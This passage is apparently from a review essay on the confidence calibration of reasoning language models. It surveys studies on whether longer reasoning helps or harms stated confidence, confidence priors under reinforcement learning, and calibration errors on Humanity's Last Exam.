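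Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, ECE equals the average confidence, which rose with more effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This is direct evidence that longer reasoning can increase a model's confidence in wrong answers. It doesn't show that discrimination got worse, because confidence in right answers may have risen as much or more, and the study doesn't report AUROC.

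Reviewing their reasoning made some models better calibrated. Mei and colleagues gave the full chain of thought to a new session of the same model and asked how confident it was in the answer. A neutral request slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE). When the prompt told the model to find flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident after rereading its reasoning, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

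Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a more consistent harm. The models they tested had to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made the models more overconfident, and accuracy reached only 48.7%, compared with 89.3% with a search tool. But this task differs from the others because the model has to know or guess a rating that experts gave, which few chains of thought could derive.

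The most recent of these studies, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), asked models for estimates that a consultant or epidemiologist might give, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. For each question, the models gave a best estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Across 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of reasoning effort.

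Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of this difference could come from better estimates, because a range of a given width is more likely to contain the true value if its centre is closer to that value. Opus's estimates were typically off by about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's by about 90%.

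More reasoning effort made the ranges wider but didn't significantly change how often they contained the truth. So overconfidence persisted, but it didn't grow with extra reasoning as it had in Lacombe et al. Hobor and colleagues corrected most of it by widening each model's ranges, using 30% of the questions to work out how much. Web search had helped a lot with the experts' ratings, but in a small trial it made these estimates worse overall. The statistics came from raw data and hadn't been published, so a search could return related but wrong figures.

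### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared long reasoning with ordinary answers, while the other studies mainly compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that already reasoned. Some reasoning can help even if more of it doesn't, and Yoon and colleagues' trial with "Wait" is consistent with this.

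The confidence scale also matters. Yoon and colleagues got their main results with ten labelled ranges, but they also asked four pairs of models for a plain probability, which is closer to what Mei and colleagues did. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model in each pair still had the lower ECE. On the harder NonambigQA, only EXAONE Deep had a clearly lower ECE than its counterpart, and GLM-Z1's was much higher than GLM-4's (0.306 against 0.217), mostly because GLM-Z1 got fewer answers right. The reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. A study that used a plain numerical scale and measured only ECE on hard questions could easily have missed this improvement.

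I expect reasoning to make a model's stated confidence more accurate when it produces new evidence about the answer, and to have little effect or do some harm when it only elaborates on a guess. In mathematics, a second method can expose an error. On a trivia question, reasoning can at least turn up another name that fits equally well. If the answer is an expert's rating or an unpublished statistic, further reasoning mostly rests on the same guess.

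### Habits that training doesn't break

Even when reasoning produces useful evidence, a model may tend to state only a few high confidence levels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence levels a model states before any calibration training. They sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small reasoning models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers received the same few high values as right ones.

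One might expect the right reward to fix this. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty, which favours honest confidence. Training lowered the ECE, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between its few favourite values until they were about right on average.

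The cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If the model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, and that value earns an average reward of uᵢ, the push towards it is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − average reward)

Training is slow to increase the use of a confidence value that a model rarely states, even if that value scores much better. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and states 95% confidence in 98 responses out of 100 and 30% in the other two. The average Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. The push towards 30% is its frequency multiplied by how far its penalty falls below the average across all responses, which is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model used both values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, some 13 times stronger.

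After training, the model still hardly adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the problems. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Wang and colleagues propose correcting the habit before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and fine-tune the model to state a confidence for each response. The target is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and a score of 1 or 0 for whether that response was right. On a question with a 30% success rate, right responses get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, which still averages to 30% across the responses. They weight all target values equally so that the model practises the whole range, and they train it on the reasoning only when the answer is right. Across 16 sets of questions and five reinforcement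 learning methods, this improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed about the same. Like the other trained methods, it needs graded answers. For zero-shot prompting, the finding suggests that a reasoning model's stated confidence of 95% may mostly reflect habit.

### Current models on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of stated confidence on hard questions is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by academics and other specialists. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, with no worked examples. Every model they tested had a calibration error above 70%.

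This is a root-mean-square (RMS) error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science that uses the same measure, defines it as

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² )

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N the number in all. Two equal bins with gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 have an ECE of 0.30 and an RMS error of 0.36. With the same bins, the RMS error is never the smaller of the two.

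The way the organisers chose questions also inflated the early errors. They accepted a question only if leading models of the time had failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, had done no better than chance. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and 900 are right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but if a test keeps only the 100 it got wrong, its calibration error on that test is 90%. The organisers didn't use newer models to select the questions, so this affects those models less.

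The newest results come from the autumn 2026 leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which uses the same measure and again asks for an answer and a confidence. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* matches some of the figures to named models. The table's last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which is the highest average confidence the model can have stated.

| Leaderboard entry | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
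|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate model | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| Second most accurate model | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Most accurate model | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |

Calibration errors have fallen far below the 70% or more seen in 2025, but higher accuracy alone could explain much of the fall. The most accurate model scores 52 percentage points higher than the least accurate, and its calibration error is 50 points lower. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and calibration error fell by 11. If an overconfident model became this much more accurate but kept stating the same confidence, its calibration error would fall by about as much. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than its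 predecessor but no better calibrated.

The second most accurate model is an exception. It was right as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error was 31 points lower, so accuracy can't account for the difference. Similar exceptions appeared in August 2025, when Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* listed one model with 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72%, and another with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34%. Some models already stated much lower confidence on these questions than others of similar ability.

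Even the exceptions may not be better at spotting their own mistakes. A model that gave 67% confidence on every answer and got 46.5% right would match the second most accurate model's figures, and the leaderboard has no AUROC or Brier score that could rule this out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) similarly notes that a model would have no calibration error if it answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

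Errors in the answer key add some uncertainty, because a correct, confident answer that is marked wrong counts as overconfident. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong, according to an earlier version of the test's Wikipedia article. The organisers partly replicated this finding and now maintain a revised version of the test.

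*ConfidenceBench* does report Brier scores, on easier questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model there too, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. One human tester was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, almost as good as Opus. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options with 25% confidence every time.
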